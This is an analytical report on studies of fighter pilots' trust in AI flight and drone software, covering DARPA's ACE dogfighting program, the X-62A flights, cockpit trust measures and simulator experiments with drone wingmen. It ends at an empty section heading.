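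Seven participants steered the software's aircraft from point to point so constantly that they neglected their own, though no briefing had encouraged this. They often became overwhelmed, took heavy damage or failed the round. Other participants never sent the software a command in four rounds, and across the whole group the amount of control made no significant difference to the score. Bowers and colleagues do not know why the seven micromanaged. They suggest studying whether micromanaging is linked to certain personality traits, and whether those traits are common among people who choose high-stakes careers.

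## AI dogfighting and the measurement of pilots' trust in flight

The participants in those simulators risked only points. In the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program, pilots sat in real jets while software flew and fought, or appeared to, and researchers tried to measure the pilots' trust from their eyes, bodies and actions. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's riskier research, began the program in 2019 with the stated aim of increasing trust in combat autonomy.

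### Why a dogfight

A dogfight is a fight between aircraft close enough for the pilots to see each other. DARPA's *ACE* sets out a plan in which the pilot decides the strategy, picks the targets and chooses the weapons, while software does the maneuvering. The pilot can then direct several uncrewed aircraft while the software maneuvers her own jet in the fight. She can't do that if she keeps checking whether the software is losing. DARPA wanted pilots to trust the software in dogfights before moving on to fights beyond visual range.

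Dogfighting also suited AI developers. *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022), a briefing by the colonel who directed operational testing of the F-35, lists the assumptions behind using AI for air combat. One is that a maneuver has both an immediate effect and an effect on the rest of the fight, so software has to weigh both. Another is that the range of situations is limited, presumably because a jet can turn only so hard and climb only so fast.

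Measurements of trust from a pilot inside the fighting aircraft may not apply to a pilot whose drone is fighting miles away, because the pilot inside has far more reason to watch the software.

The program announcement, quoted in Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen*, promised to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" trust. Calibrating trust can conflict with increasing it, because a display must sometimes prompt the pilot to trust the system less, as *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) points out. Those slides come from SoarTech, the company that led the first phase of the trust research.

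Defense One compared the idea to "freestyle" chess, in which players who could consult computers beat both the best players and the best computers. The studies that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled are less encouraging, although DARPA did give the pilot and the AI separate tasks, the arrangement Vaccaro's team found most promising.

### Five wins in a simulator

DARPA first had to find out whether software could dogfight. It hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to build a simulated arena where AI agents could learn basic fighter maneuvers. *AlphaDogfight Trials* describes how the laboratory also wrote practice opponents for the agents and evaluated the results. Eight contractor teams competed. In August 2020 the winning agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot, a graduate of the Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course, 5–0 in simulated dogfights. Javorsek attributes the win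 to the agent's better aiming and decisions.

The agent won five straight fights, but that is a small sample. If the fights were independent, the result shows with 95 percent confidence only that the agent would beat that pilot more than about 55 percent of the time under the same rules. The trials also could not show whether a pilot would trust such an agent, because nobody was sitting in the aircraft it flew.

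### What the researchers measured in the cockpit

The flight tests for the trust research took place at the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), Air Force test pilots flew there in L-29s, two-seat training jets with cockpit sensors that record a pilot's bodily responses. The pilot performed a commander's task during the dogfight, while a helmet-mounted eye tracker recorded how she divided her attention between that task and the fight. She could take the controls if she disliked what the software was doing.

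Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, tested this approach with nine pilots in nine live-flight scenarios. They recorded eye movements, workload and performance on the second task. They identified three possible signs of trust, which were whether the pilot disengaged the software, how much the pilot cross-checked it, and how hard the pilot was working, and validated them against trust questionnaires. Unlike questionnaire answers, these signs are available during the fight, when a designer could still act on them.

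In a hypothetical example, a pilot has a list of drones to direct while software flies a one-minute dogfight. On the first run she looks at the fight for 30 seconds and at the list for 30, and on the second she looks at the fight for only 12. She could be watching the fight less because she trusts the software more, or because the second opponent was easier or the list was longer.

Each of the signals has explanations other than trust:

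| Signal | Reading as trust | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot takes the controls | She distrusts the software | The software really is failing, or a test rule requires it |
| She often looks at the fight | She distrusts the software | The fight is close, or the second task leaves her time to look |
| Her heart rate rises or she sweats more | The software worries her | Hard turns, heat, effort, or fear of the opponent |
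| She does the second task well | Trust frees her attention | She is skilled at the task, or the fight is slow |

Eye movements are the best-studied of these signals. According to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of trust measures, researchers usually count how often and how long people look at the area that shows the automation's work. Studies that used the pattern of eye movements instead have produced inconsistent results. Eye tracking works best when the automation has its own distinct area to look at, which it lacks in a dogfight. A pilot watching the enemy aircraft may be checking the software or keeping track of the enemy.

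Eye movements also reveal workload. *Estimating Pilots' Cognitive Load From Ocular Parameters Through Simulation and In-Flight Studies* describes eye tracking in three flights of a Hawk training jet and one of a Jaguar attack aircraft, including hard turns and dive attacks. Its purpose was to estimate the pilots' workload, not their trust in a machine. If eye tracking is used to measure both, it can be hard to tell a busy pilot from a suspicious one.

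Researchers at Iowa knew that workload complicated the measurement of trust. Thompson's (2022) master's thesis, *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, examined how a pilot's workload changes during air combat while an AI flies. Possible causes of these changes included the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions, the pilot's other tasks and what the displays show. Because distance and position change from second to second, researchers can't interpret a rising signal as falling trust when the opponent closes in unless they compare it with the same moment in another fight. A better test would repeat a fight with a good agent and a bad one and see whether the signals differ.

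In *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario*, Lyons, Highland and colleagues (2022) had six Test Pilot School students rate how appropriately an agent behaved against adversaries of low, medium and high difficulty. The ratings changed with the difficulty. The agent may have fought differently against stronger opponents and the students noticed, which would be a good sign for the calibration of their trust. Or the same maneuver may look worse when the other side is winning. A human pilot flew the aircraft, following the agent's directions, so the students were safer than they would be with software at the controls.

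### Helping the pilot decide when to look

Measuring trust is useful only if somebody can tell whether it is too high or too low. Taylor's slides borrow a rule for this from Okamura and Yamada. It compares three probabilities of success at a task: *P*<sub>auto</sub> is the machine's actual chance, *P*<sub>trust</sub> is the user's estimate of that chance, and *P*<sub>man</sub> is the user's own chance without the machine. Then

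overtrust: *P*<sub>trust</sub> > *P*<sub>man</sub> and *P*<sub>man</sub> > *P*<sub>auto</sub>

undertrust: *P*<sub>trust</sub> < *P*<sub>man</sub> and *P*<sub>man</sub> < *P*<sub>auto</sub>

Suppose a pilot would win 70 percent of such fights by hand. If she believes the software would win 80 percent when it would actually win 60, she overtrusts it and will leave it in control when she should take over. If she believes it would win 95 percent when it would actually win 75, her estimate is 20 points too high, but the rule does not count this as an error because the software should still fly. The rule counts only errors that lead to the wrong choice of who flies, so it is narrower than calibrated trust and more practical for a cockpit display that should interrupt only when the pilot should change who is flying.

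The rule depends on numbers that are hard to get in a dogfight. SoarTech used a separate program to judge the software by its past performance in similar situations, and displayed the result as the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. Taylor reports that this estimate was hard to compute and would be useful only if it was reliable. A wrong estimate could push the pilot's trust in the wrong direction.

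The company tested its displays on pilots in virtual reality. One indicator showed whether the aircraft was on the offensive, neutral or on the defensive, and another warned of the direction and force of coming turns. Pilots found the first indicator useful, though some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive. The turn warning did not fully work during the evaluation. The software reassessed the fight several times a second, faster than a person can follow, so the designers had to slow the display down.

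Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention. Pilots did non-flying tasks during live combat maneuvers, with and without the aid, while the researchers recorded their gaze, head position, workload, performance and trust. With the aid, performance and trust rose and workload fell. The autonomous agents' control was simulated, so the study shows how pilots respond to apparent autonomy. It does not show that higher trust improved performance, because an aid that tells pilots when to look could improve both directly. The aid would be harmful if it raised trust by the same amount when the agent was bad.

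The Iowa flights led to a larger simulator event at the Test Pilot School in January 2023, which assessed how well pilots and agents were aligned. DARPA planned to follow it with trust-calibration flights in the X-62A later that year.

### The X-62A against a crewed F-16

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. The Test Pilot School flies it at Edwards Air Force Base in California. ACE had planned to use smaller aircraft before a full-size jet, but the X-62A let it skip that phase and save a year or more.

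The first AI flights took place from December 1 to 16, 2022. AFRL counts 12 test flights, in which ACE's agents dogfought simulated opponents and AFRL's own agents fought one-on-one beyond visual range. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins laboratory supplied different agents for ACE. DARPA reported no major problems, but the aircraft did not behave exactly as it had in simulation.

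In September 2023 the X-62A fought an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, an Air Force release, reports that the AI agents began with defensive maneuvers and then moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered that distance in about 1.1 seconds. The alert pilots in the ground-collision research needed two seconds to respond to a warning. A safety pilot who waited for clear evidence of a failure at that range would have been too late, so safety also depended on the limits in the software and on pilots stepping in early.

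The safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights. According to a DARPA video described in Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, the X-62A also never broke the norms that human pilots follow for safe flight. This is good evidence that the team could test learned software at close quarters without an accident, which was the purpose of the tests.

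The clean record is weaker evidence about how often the AI would fail. The program flew 21 test flights from December 2022 to September 2023, and only some of them were dogfights against a crewed jet. Even if all 21 had been dogfights with no takeover, the true takeover rate could be as high as 13 percent of flights, at 95 percent confidence. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the program, nearly 5,000 per flight on average. In Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight*, Colonel James Valpiani, the school's commandant, describes loading changes while the jet waited to take off and switching between versions of an agent in the air. Changing software this quickly helps developers, but it means the clean record covers a series of programs, and the final version flew only some of the flights.

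Officials refused to say who won the dogfights, citing national security. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE at DARPA, said the question didn't capture the nuance of the testing. His objection was reasonable, since the team was mainly trying to show that it could test such software safely. But Valpiani defined trust in ACE as whether the AI achieves the objectives of the dogfight while complying with the norms pilots learn. Outsiders have only officials' statements that the AI complied with the norms, and almost no information about whether it achieved the objectives except that the agents "performed well".

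Valpiani's definition also describes the machine, so it defines trustworthiness. The Iowa flights measured the pilots' attitudes and behavior. Judging whether trust is calibrated requires measuring both the machine's trustworthiness and the pilots' trust, for the same software in the same kind of fight. The Pentagon may have combined these measurements, but the public cannot tell whether the pilots who trusted the X-62A's agents were right to do so.

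### Why learned behavior is hard to predict

Valpiani told reporters in 2024 that there was no path to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning. Part of the problem is that it is hard to see why the software makes a given choice. The Test Pilot School had also seen agents behave unexpectedly, and a safety pilot has only seconds to judge a strange turn.

Javorsek compares two ways to build a dogfighting program. In the first, engineers write the rules by hand, which makes it fairly easy to check that the program does what they intended. But each new situation requires more rules, so the work of designing and testing grows exponentially. The second is deep reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trying actions in simulation and receiving rewards. It can discover tactics nobody wrote down, but these are much harder to explain and verify. He favors a mixture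 in which learned parts propose tactics and a hierarchy with hand-written rules makes the whole system easier to explain.

He also offers a procedure for deciding whether a system that testers cannot fully predict is fit to fly:

1. If physics predicts every output, with at most small, well-behaved errors, test it in the usual way.
2. If it does not, ask whether testers can put firm physical limits on what the system does. If they cannot, redesign the test or the system.
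3. If they can, test it, and calculate the risk from those limits and from whatever prediction is possible.

By this standard, unpredictable software is acceptable if the worst it can do is tolerable. For example, a dogfighting agent might be free to choose any turn as long as independent software stops it from flying below a set altitude or too close to the other jet. Javorsek notes that the F-35 is already hard to predict because its subsystems are highly interconnected, so learned software makes an existing problem worse.

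Engineers can set a minimum distance between two friendly aircraft in a test, but they can't set a limit that keeps software from choosing a poor tactic or falling for a decoy. A pilot who sees the safety limits work every day may also come to trust the software's judgment in combat, for which she has much less evidence.

### What a demonstration can prove

On May 2, 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the front seat of the X-62A. The AI maneuvered the jet at more than 550 miles per hour in pursuit of a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). *SECAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB* (U.S. Air Force) reports that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot behind him touched the controls. Kendall trusted the software in the strict sense because he made himself vulnerable to it, though the safety pilot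 reduced the risk.

A senior official's flight can make other people more willing to try the technology, just as test pilots came to trust Auto GCAS partly through demonstrations. Before the flight, Valpiani said the plan was a strong sign that the school's work was feeding into the Collaborative Combat Aircraft.

But a single flight provides very little evidence about reliability. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the software needs a human takeover in one flight out of 10 or in one out of 1,000. After one flight without a takeover, the chance that the true rate is one in 10 falls only from 50 percent to 47. After 21 such flights with unchanged software, it is about 10 percent. The first flight probably raises people's confidence more than any later one, although it provides no more evidence than the others.

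Javorsek made a similar argument about the whole program by comparing it with self-driving cars. He estimated that the car industry would take 20 years, thousands of vehicles and hundreds of millions of miles to go from partial to full automation, with a person watching and ready to take over. The Air Force was trying to make the same change with one aircraft and very few flight hours. He thought it should start with features that help a pilot, such as Death Claw, which kept the gun on target in the last part of an attack. The pilots who flew with Death Claw in 2017, in the aircraft that later became the X-62A, all liked it.

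Javorsek cites an estimate that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles to show that it is at least as trustworthy as a human driver. The estimate follows from the rule that, to show with 95 percent confidence that an event happens less than once in *N* miles, a fleet must drive about 3*N* miles without one. American drivers at the time had about one death per 92 million miles. For aircraft, Javorsek proposed flying whole squadrons for thousands of hours and counting hours per disengagement. By the same rule, showing that pilots need to take over less than once in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours without a takeover.

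Hours per disengagement depends on both how much the pilot trusts the software and how well the software works, so it is an imperfect measure of either. Highland and colleagues treat disengagement as a sign of the pilot's trust, while Javorsek would use it to measure the software's performance. A bad agent can look reliable because a pilot who overtrusts it rarely takes over, and a good agent can look poor because its pilot is suspicious. Testers could reduce the problem by replaying each takeover in simulation to see what the software would have done next. They would also need to replay flights in which the pilot should have taken over but did not.

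### Tests in 2025 and 2026

The combat flights continued in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE* timeline. Breaking Defense reported that year that the Air Force was also adapting more F-16s to test autonomy, in a program called VENOM. Several jets could fly many more hours than one, so VENOM is a step toward the full squadrons Javorsek wanted.

In late 2025, during a Test Pilot School project called Have Remy, the AI flying the X-62A evaded a simulated surface-to-air missile after the cockpit received a warning, according to Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026). Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports that the school's students defined the scenario and helped shape the AI's training, which took hours and drew on billions of simulated missions. Their involvement may give them a better idea of where the software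 fails than pilots who receive a finished product would have. But people who build something also tend to like it, as the researchers who studied Auto GCAS's test pilots warned.

First Lieutenant James Wang, who watched from the front seat as the AI banked and dove, told Aerospace America that the flight was "extremely nauseating". Nausea can make people sweat and look away from a display whether or not they trust the AI. It would also make the second task harder, so it could distort several of the trust signals at once.

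Two test programs followed in April 2026. In the first, called HAVE HEAT, an infrared pod tracked a live T-38 jet, and the AI used the pod's data to fly the X-62A into position for an attack. Earlier tests had mostly fed the software simulated target data, which let engineers study one problem at a time. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* points out that real sensor data is noisy and incomplete. The AI made 27 intercepts over eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Using a real sensor closes an important gap between simulation and flight, and it makes the software's mistakes more relevant to combat. A safety pilot was aboard every flight.

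The other program, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested improved safety rules that keep the aircraft within limits its users set. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026) reports that the program also put another company's AI agent on the aircraft. Rules that work with any agent are valuable because testers could keep them in place while developers change the agent. Pilots would then have one part of the system with a track record that carries over between versions.

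The next upgrade will give the X-62A a radar, more computing power and modern data links. These additions will make its practice fights more realistic and greatly increase the number of situations testers would have to check.

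## Fighter pilots and simulated drone wingmen

A drone wingman is a separate aircraft, perhaps miles from the pilot, whereas the X-62A's software flew the aircraft the pilot was sitting in. The pilot flies her own aircraft while giving orders to several drones at once. She cannot feel what a drone is doing or grab its controls, so her trust has to come from the information it sends and what she learned about it beforehand. AFRL asked fighter pilots, before their squadrons had drone wingmen, what would keep them from trusting one. It later had pilots work with four simulated drones.

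### What pilots expected to go wrong

On the same unit visits where they asked about Auto GCAS, AFRL researchers also asked 166 fighter pilots about two machines their squadrons did not have. Of these pilots, 131 flew the F-16 and 35 flew the F-22. Each read a description of an autonomous wingman, a robotic aircraft that would fly itself and carry out broad orders from the flight lead, the pilot in charge of the formation. The researchers then asked for the biggest barrier to trusting it, and pilots could name more than one.

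The pilots worried most about workload. They already fly, talk on the radio and run the attack, and they expected that leading a drone would add to all of it. Both F-16 and F-22 pilots also disliked having no human in the drone to make decisions, because they feared it would choose wrongly in a hard situation. F-16 pilots doubted its reliability, and F-22 pilots doubted that it could adapt to something new. Some worried that an enemy would hack it, that it would fly into them, or that it was unclear who would be responsible for its actions.

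The pilots had narrower objections to the other machine, a system that takes the controls to prevent a midair collision. They did not want it to pull them away from another jet when they needed to be close, as in dogfight practice or when checking a damaged aircraft. They also doubted the data links it depends on. Testers can investigate both objections by flying the system, as engineers did with Auto GCAS. It is much harder to test whether a drone will decide well in a situation nobody has thought of. The researchers suggested that pilots worried more broadly about the drone partly because it was still a concept and partly because it would do many more things.

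Pilots also saw advantages in drones, which could attack the most dangerous targets in place of a person, carry extra weapons and sensors, and jam missile batteries.

These answers are a poor guide to how pilots will behave, because the question assumed there was a barrier and the pilots were judging an aircraft from a written description. A pilot who expects the drone to add work may find that it reduces her workload. The answers are more useful as a list of things to test, starting with workload.

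The pilots seemed to want a drone that would think like a human. The researchers thought this was the wrong goal and preferred to divide the work according to each partner's strengths. They also recommended showing pilots videos of the drone succeeding and failing, then training pilots with it in situations that push it to its limits. They had seen the effect of video after most of the interviews, when an expert on the collision system was available to talk to the pilots. The pilots' trust rose almost immediately when he showed them a test in which the system handled a close, high-speed pass. One successful pass is slim evidence of how often the system fails, so there is good reason to show the failures as well.

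### The pilot as parent

*The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* describes interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots about how an unethical act by an autonomous teammate would affect their trust in it. The pilots saw themselves as parents of a machine that was still developing, and they would feel responsible for its behavior. They might not lose trust in the machine if it acted unethically at that stage, but they probably would if it did the same thing once they thought it had matured.

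To trust the drone again, the pilots would want to understand how it had reached its decision, but they doubted they could follow a machine's reasoning. They would also expect it to indicate that it was improving or planned to improve.

The pilots' patience with an immature machine does not mean that they would trust it much. If they expect it to make mistakes, their trust starts low, and a mistake would lower it only a little.

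A drone's maturity is also harder to judge than a child's, because a software update can make the drone worse at something it used to do well. The X-62A team sometimes loaded software changes while the jet waited to take off. A pilot who judged her drone mature last month might therefore be flying with one that behaves differently today. Squadrons could avoid this problem by basing each drone's permissions on the test record of its current software instead of on the pilots' sense of its maturity.

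Some of the pilots AFRL interviewed had worried about who would be accountable for a drone, and these 14 pilots expected to carry much of that responsibility themselves. A pilot who will answer for everything a drone does has good reason to watch it closely, which is the extra work that AFRL's pilots feared.

### One faulty drone among four

When one of four drones makes a mistake, the pilot has to decide how much to trust the other three. Psychologists have two theories about this: component-specific trust, in which people judge each machine on its own record, and system-wide trust, in which one machine's errors lower people's trust in all of them. Mator and Piper, in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, trace the evidence for system-wide trust to a 2009 study by Keller and Rice, in which errors by one automated aid lowered people's trust in others that worked properly.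 Researchers call this the pull-down effect, or contagion.

Shaw's students showed the same tendency, rating one faulty drone and three perfect ones about equally. In combat, a pilot who gave up on four drones because one malfunctioned would lose the use of three good ones.

Joseph Lyons of AFRL and four colleagues looked for the effect in 13 experienced fighter pilots, some of them retired, who had flown aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, describes the results, and Mator and Piper's slides, from before the experiment was finished, give the procedure. Each pilot sat in an immersive cockpit simulator and flew six attack scenarios with four drones:

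1. The pilot watched the drones for errors.
2. In four of the six scenarios, one drone lagged behind the formation and then corrected itself.
3. The pilot reported the problem. If he had not done so within 20 seconds, an air battle manager told him about it over the headset.
4. He chose one of the four drones to strike a valuable target on the ground.
5. He said which drone had made an error and how severe it was, and rated his trust in the drones and how mentally demanding they were to use, on seven-point scales.

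Each pilot therefore saw 24 drones. Four were faulty, 12 flew beside a faulty one, and eight flew in scenarios without a fault. If a faulty drone lowers trust in the drones flying with it, pilots should trust the 12 that flew beside a faulty one less than the eight in fault-free scenarios.

The pilots distinguished the faulty drone from the good ones, and their trust in the good ones did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The faulty drone did significantly raise their workload, and pilots who trusted a drone more reported less workload with it. That correlation is weak evidence that trust reduces workload. A lagging drone gives the pilot more to watch and report, and also a reason to trust it less, so the fault alone could explain both ratings.

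Dolan attributes the difference from earlier studies to the pilots' expertise. That is plausible, since fighter pilots spend their careers judging individual wingmen. But the pilots also had better information than Shaw's students. They could see a drone fall behind, and if they missed it, someone told them within 20 seconds. The students had to find the faulty drone from photographs. Many faults in a real drone would be closer to the students' problem, since a drone can misread radar signals while holding perfect formation.

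The lag was also a mild fault that corrected itself and did no damage, so the experiment gives little idea of how pilots would feel about the other drones after one had fired at the wrong target.

When one drone lags, pilots are sometimes right to trust the others less. A worn engine affects only the drone that has it, but a software flaw affects every drone running the same software. In that case, a pilot who trusts the others as much as before is overtrusting them. Pilots using Auto GCAS tended to blame hardware when the system went wrong, and the same habit would lead them to decide too quickly that the other drones are fine.

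The experiment could examine this because some scenarios used four drones of one type, named SNAKE or LION, while others used two of each, with hints that the types had different capabilities. A pilot who suspected a flaw shared by the SNAKEs would trust the other SNAKE less and keep trusting the LIONs as before. The mix of types made no significant difference to the pilots' attitudes or behavior, which surprised Lyons. He told Dolan that the scenario may not have given pilots enough reason to care which type they were using.

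### What 13 pilots can show

A nonsignificant result means only that the data are compatible with no effect, and they may also be compatible with a large one. In a hypothetical example, a faulty drone lowers pilots' trust in the other drones by an average of half a point on the seven-point scale, and the drop varies among pilots with a standard deviation of one point. An experiment with 13 pilots would find a significant drop only about 38 percent of the time, and it would take about 34 pilots to find one 80 percent of the time. Lyons's team had planned on 16 pilots, which would have raised the chance to about 46 percent.

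With the same invented numbers, the average from 13 pilots has a margin of error of about 0.6 points. If the pilots' trust in the good drones fell by 0.2 points in the experiment, the true change could be anything from a rise of 0.4 to a fall of 0.8, and a designer would want to know about a fall that large.

Repeating the scenarios makes each pilot's own average steadier, but 312 drones seen by 13 people are still the opinions of 13 people.

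The experiment detected the rise in workload, but the pull-down effect is harder to detect because a fault should affect a pilot's view of the faulty drone much more than his view of the drones beside it. To show that the effect is absent, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a drop would matter, then show that the whole margin of error falls below that size. If they chose half a point, this test would also take roughly 35 pilots. Lyons called the sample pretty small and said that other researchers need to repeat the study with other people and in other settings.

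Because the pilot had to send one of the four drones on the strike at the end of each scenario, his choice can show which one he trusted most or least, but not whether he trusted all of them less than before.

### Rating trust in the middle of a mission

Lyons's pilots rated the drones after each scenario, when they already knew how it had turned out. Researchers at CAE, a company that sells military flight training and simulators, wanted ratings during the mission. *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo et al., 2023) introduced the Continuous Online Numerical Score (CONS), which runs from 1, for no trust in the system's recommendations, to 5, for total trust. A prompt flashes 30 seconds into the mission and again 30 seconds after each rating. The participant presses one of three keys to raise the score by a point, lower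 it or leave it unchanged, and can also change it between prompts. Researchers can then compare each action with the trust the participant reported shortly before.

The experiment had 28 participants, only five of whom had experience operating drones. Each participant directed four or eight drones to search for 20 survivors of a simulated tornado in Houston and deliver supplies to those they found. The software suggested flight paths, which alternated between good and poor in three-minute blocks. A poor suggestion might send a drone out of the search area or through smoke. Participants could check a suggestion on the map, or accept or reject it without checking it.

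Participants who had just given a higher rating were more likely to accept suggestions unread, which is some evidence that the rating measures trust. The link was modest (Cohen's *w* of 0.26, where 0.1 is small and 0.3 medium), and participants rarely accepted suggestions unread. Of the 841 sets the software presented, they checked 81 percent, rejected 96 sets unread and accepted 23 unread.

Participants' trust ratings did not meaningfully correlate with their task performance. Hartzler and colleagues think participants checked the software's suggestions so often because the workload was low, which would also explain the lack of correlation. When people have time to check nearly every suggestion, they can judge each on its merits, so their trust in the software hardly affects what they do. A fighter pilot over enemy missile sites would have to skip some checks, and which ones she skipped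 would depend on how much she trusted the software.

Participants in the study often ignored the flashing prompt until somebody told them to respond, which suggests it may not work well in a cockpit. The study also does little to address the pilots' fear of extra work. Participants with eight drones found 83 percent of the survivors, compared with 91 percent for those with four, but those with eight had to search almost twice the area for the same number of survivors.

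### Targets, decoys and misleading advice

CAE next used the rating scale in an F-16 simulator study, *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025). Fourteen military pilots, who averaged about 1,600 flight hours, and fourteen people with little or no flying experience flew the simulator while directing four drones from a tablet. Their mission was to suppress enemy air defenses by finding and destroying the radars and missile launchers that threaten aircraft.

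Each mission lasted up to 15 minutes and had five contacts, some real targets and some decoys. The software combined the drones' sensor readings into a confidence score for each contact, and participants were to treat a score above 80 percent as a recommendation to attack. They could also open each drone's readings to check whether the combined score made sense. After they attacked a contact or dismissed it as a decoy, they received a report on whether they had been right. In two of the missions, some fishing boats turned hostile and participants had to steer around them, which was meant to add workload.

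Everyone flew the same four missions, though not in the same order. The experimenters decided in advance when the advice would be right:

| Mission | Advice on the five contacts, in order | Share right | Trust during the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong, wrong, wrong, right, right | 40% | Low |
| 2 | Right throughout | 100% | High |
| 3 | Right, right, right, wrong, wrong | 60% | High |
| 4 | Wrong throughout | 0% | Low |

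This description of the missions follows the paper's results section. In the methods section's schedule, the system is wrong throughout mission 3 and right at first in mission 4. The results section is probably correct, because on the other schedule participants would have trusted a system that was wrong every time.

Mean trust was 3.82 out of 5 in missions 2 and 3 combined and 2.37 in missions 1 and 4. The experimenters caused this large gap by changing the advice, so it is good evidence that accurate advice raises trust. It is also the least surprising finding in the study, since participants learned after every decision whether the advice had been right. The averages combine pilots with novices, so half of the participants had hardly flown.

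The averages come from a version of the scale that gives more weight to ratings made soon after a report on whether a decision was right. This weighting makes the scale more sensitive to the advice and probably makes the gap look wider than a plain average would.

### Whether first impressions last

Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchors trust for the rest of a mission. Trust did not differ significantly between mission 2, where the advice stayed good, and mission 3, where it went bad after three contacts. Trust also did not differ significantly between mission 1, where the advice started bad but recovered, and mission 4, where it stayed bad.

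If a pilot's first impression of a drone persists, a mission that starts well and goes bad is more dangerous than one that starts badly and improves. A drone's sensors might work on the way to the target and then fail under jamming, and the pilot would keep trusting them when a mistake would do the most harm. If the drone starts badly and recovers, she loses only the help it could have given her.

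But the early advice made up most of the advice in the two mixed missions. A participant who was unaffected by first impressions, and who rated her trust at 4 whenever the latest advice was right and at 2 whenever it was wrong, would average 3.2 in mission 3 and 2.8 in mission 1. So part of the difference between those missions would appear even without anchoring. A better test would compare only the ratings people gave after the advice changed.

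The 2023 study is a fairer test in this respect, because every mission had equal amounts of good and poor advice and only the order differed. Participants who saw poor suggestions first rejected an average of 2.68 good ones over the whole mission, compared with 2.05 for those who saw good suggestions first. But the two groups' overall trust ratings did not differ significantly. First impressions seem to have affected what people accepted more than how much they said they trusted the software.

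Trust did not carry over from one mission to the next, which Scielzo and Lin attributed to the system's unpredictability. Pilots in a squadron that flies with the same drones for months would have more past missions to remember, and their trust might be harder to raise or lower.

### Did trust improve the score?

When the advice was good, participants followed it more often and identified more contacts correctly. To see whether trust itself was related to performance, Scielzo and Lin measured trust through participants' ratings during the mission and a questionnaire on trust in robots afterward.

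The questionnaire scores correlated with the share of contacts identified correctly (*r* = 0.41, about 17 percent shared variation) and with how often participants followed the recommendations (*r* = 0.48, about 23 percent). The ratings during the mission correlated positively with both, but not significantly. Yet the paper's discussion section states that both trust measures were related to performance, "with higher trust leading to higher performance" when the advice was good. Only the questionnaire scores were significantly related to performance, and the results do not show that trust caused better performance for either measure.

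There are good reasons to doubt that trust caused the higher scores. The correlations appear to combine missions with good advice and missions with bad advice, so they may reflect only the quality of the advice. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after learning how many contacts they had got right, so their results may have affected their trust.

The statistical analysis also treats each mission as a separate case, although every participant flew four. The accuracy figure is based on 81 missions, but 28 people flying four each should have produced 112.

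The trust ratings during the mission did not correlate with accuracy, which is odd because both rose sharply in the missions with good advice. Scielzo and Lin may have calculated the correlation in a way that removed the differences between missions. If so, the lack of correlation would be more interesting, because it would mean that people who trusted the same advice more did no better.

That would also make sense. Half the advice in the study was wrong, so trusting it would have hurt about as often as it helped.

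Workload had a weaker effect than the researchers expected. In mission 1, participants who reported more workload followed the advice less (*r* = −0.51) and identified fewer contacts correctly (*r* = −0.45), but there were no significant links in the other missions. Scielzo and Lin suspect the hostile boats were not demanding enough.

They also looked for signs of trust in the pilots' heart rates, but the simulator's metal shell interfered with the wrist sensors and much of the data was lost. The remaining data showed a statistically significant change in heart rate around the reports on whether a decision had been right. The change was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which is far too small for a display to use in estimating one pilot's trust at a given moment.

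The pilots scored higher than the novices on a questionnaire about their general trust in technology (3.96 against 3.58 out of 5), contrary to the usual picture of fighter pilots as skeptics. But their average age was 50, about 17 years older than the novices, so they may not resemble the younger pilots who will fly with the first real drones.

CAE paid for the study and has a commercial interest in the subject. The paper recommends the company's own rating scale to designers of cockpit displays, and it concludes that training for human-machine teams lacks defined skills, standards and places to rehearse, all of which a training company could sell. The discussion also differs from the results in a way that favors the scale. The study is still useful because Scielzo and Lin published the results that went against them, and few public experiments have put military pilots in a fighter simulator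 with several drones.

### Adding drones to AFRL's simulators

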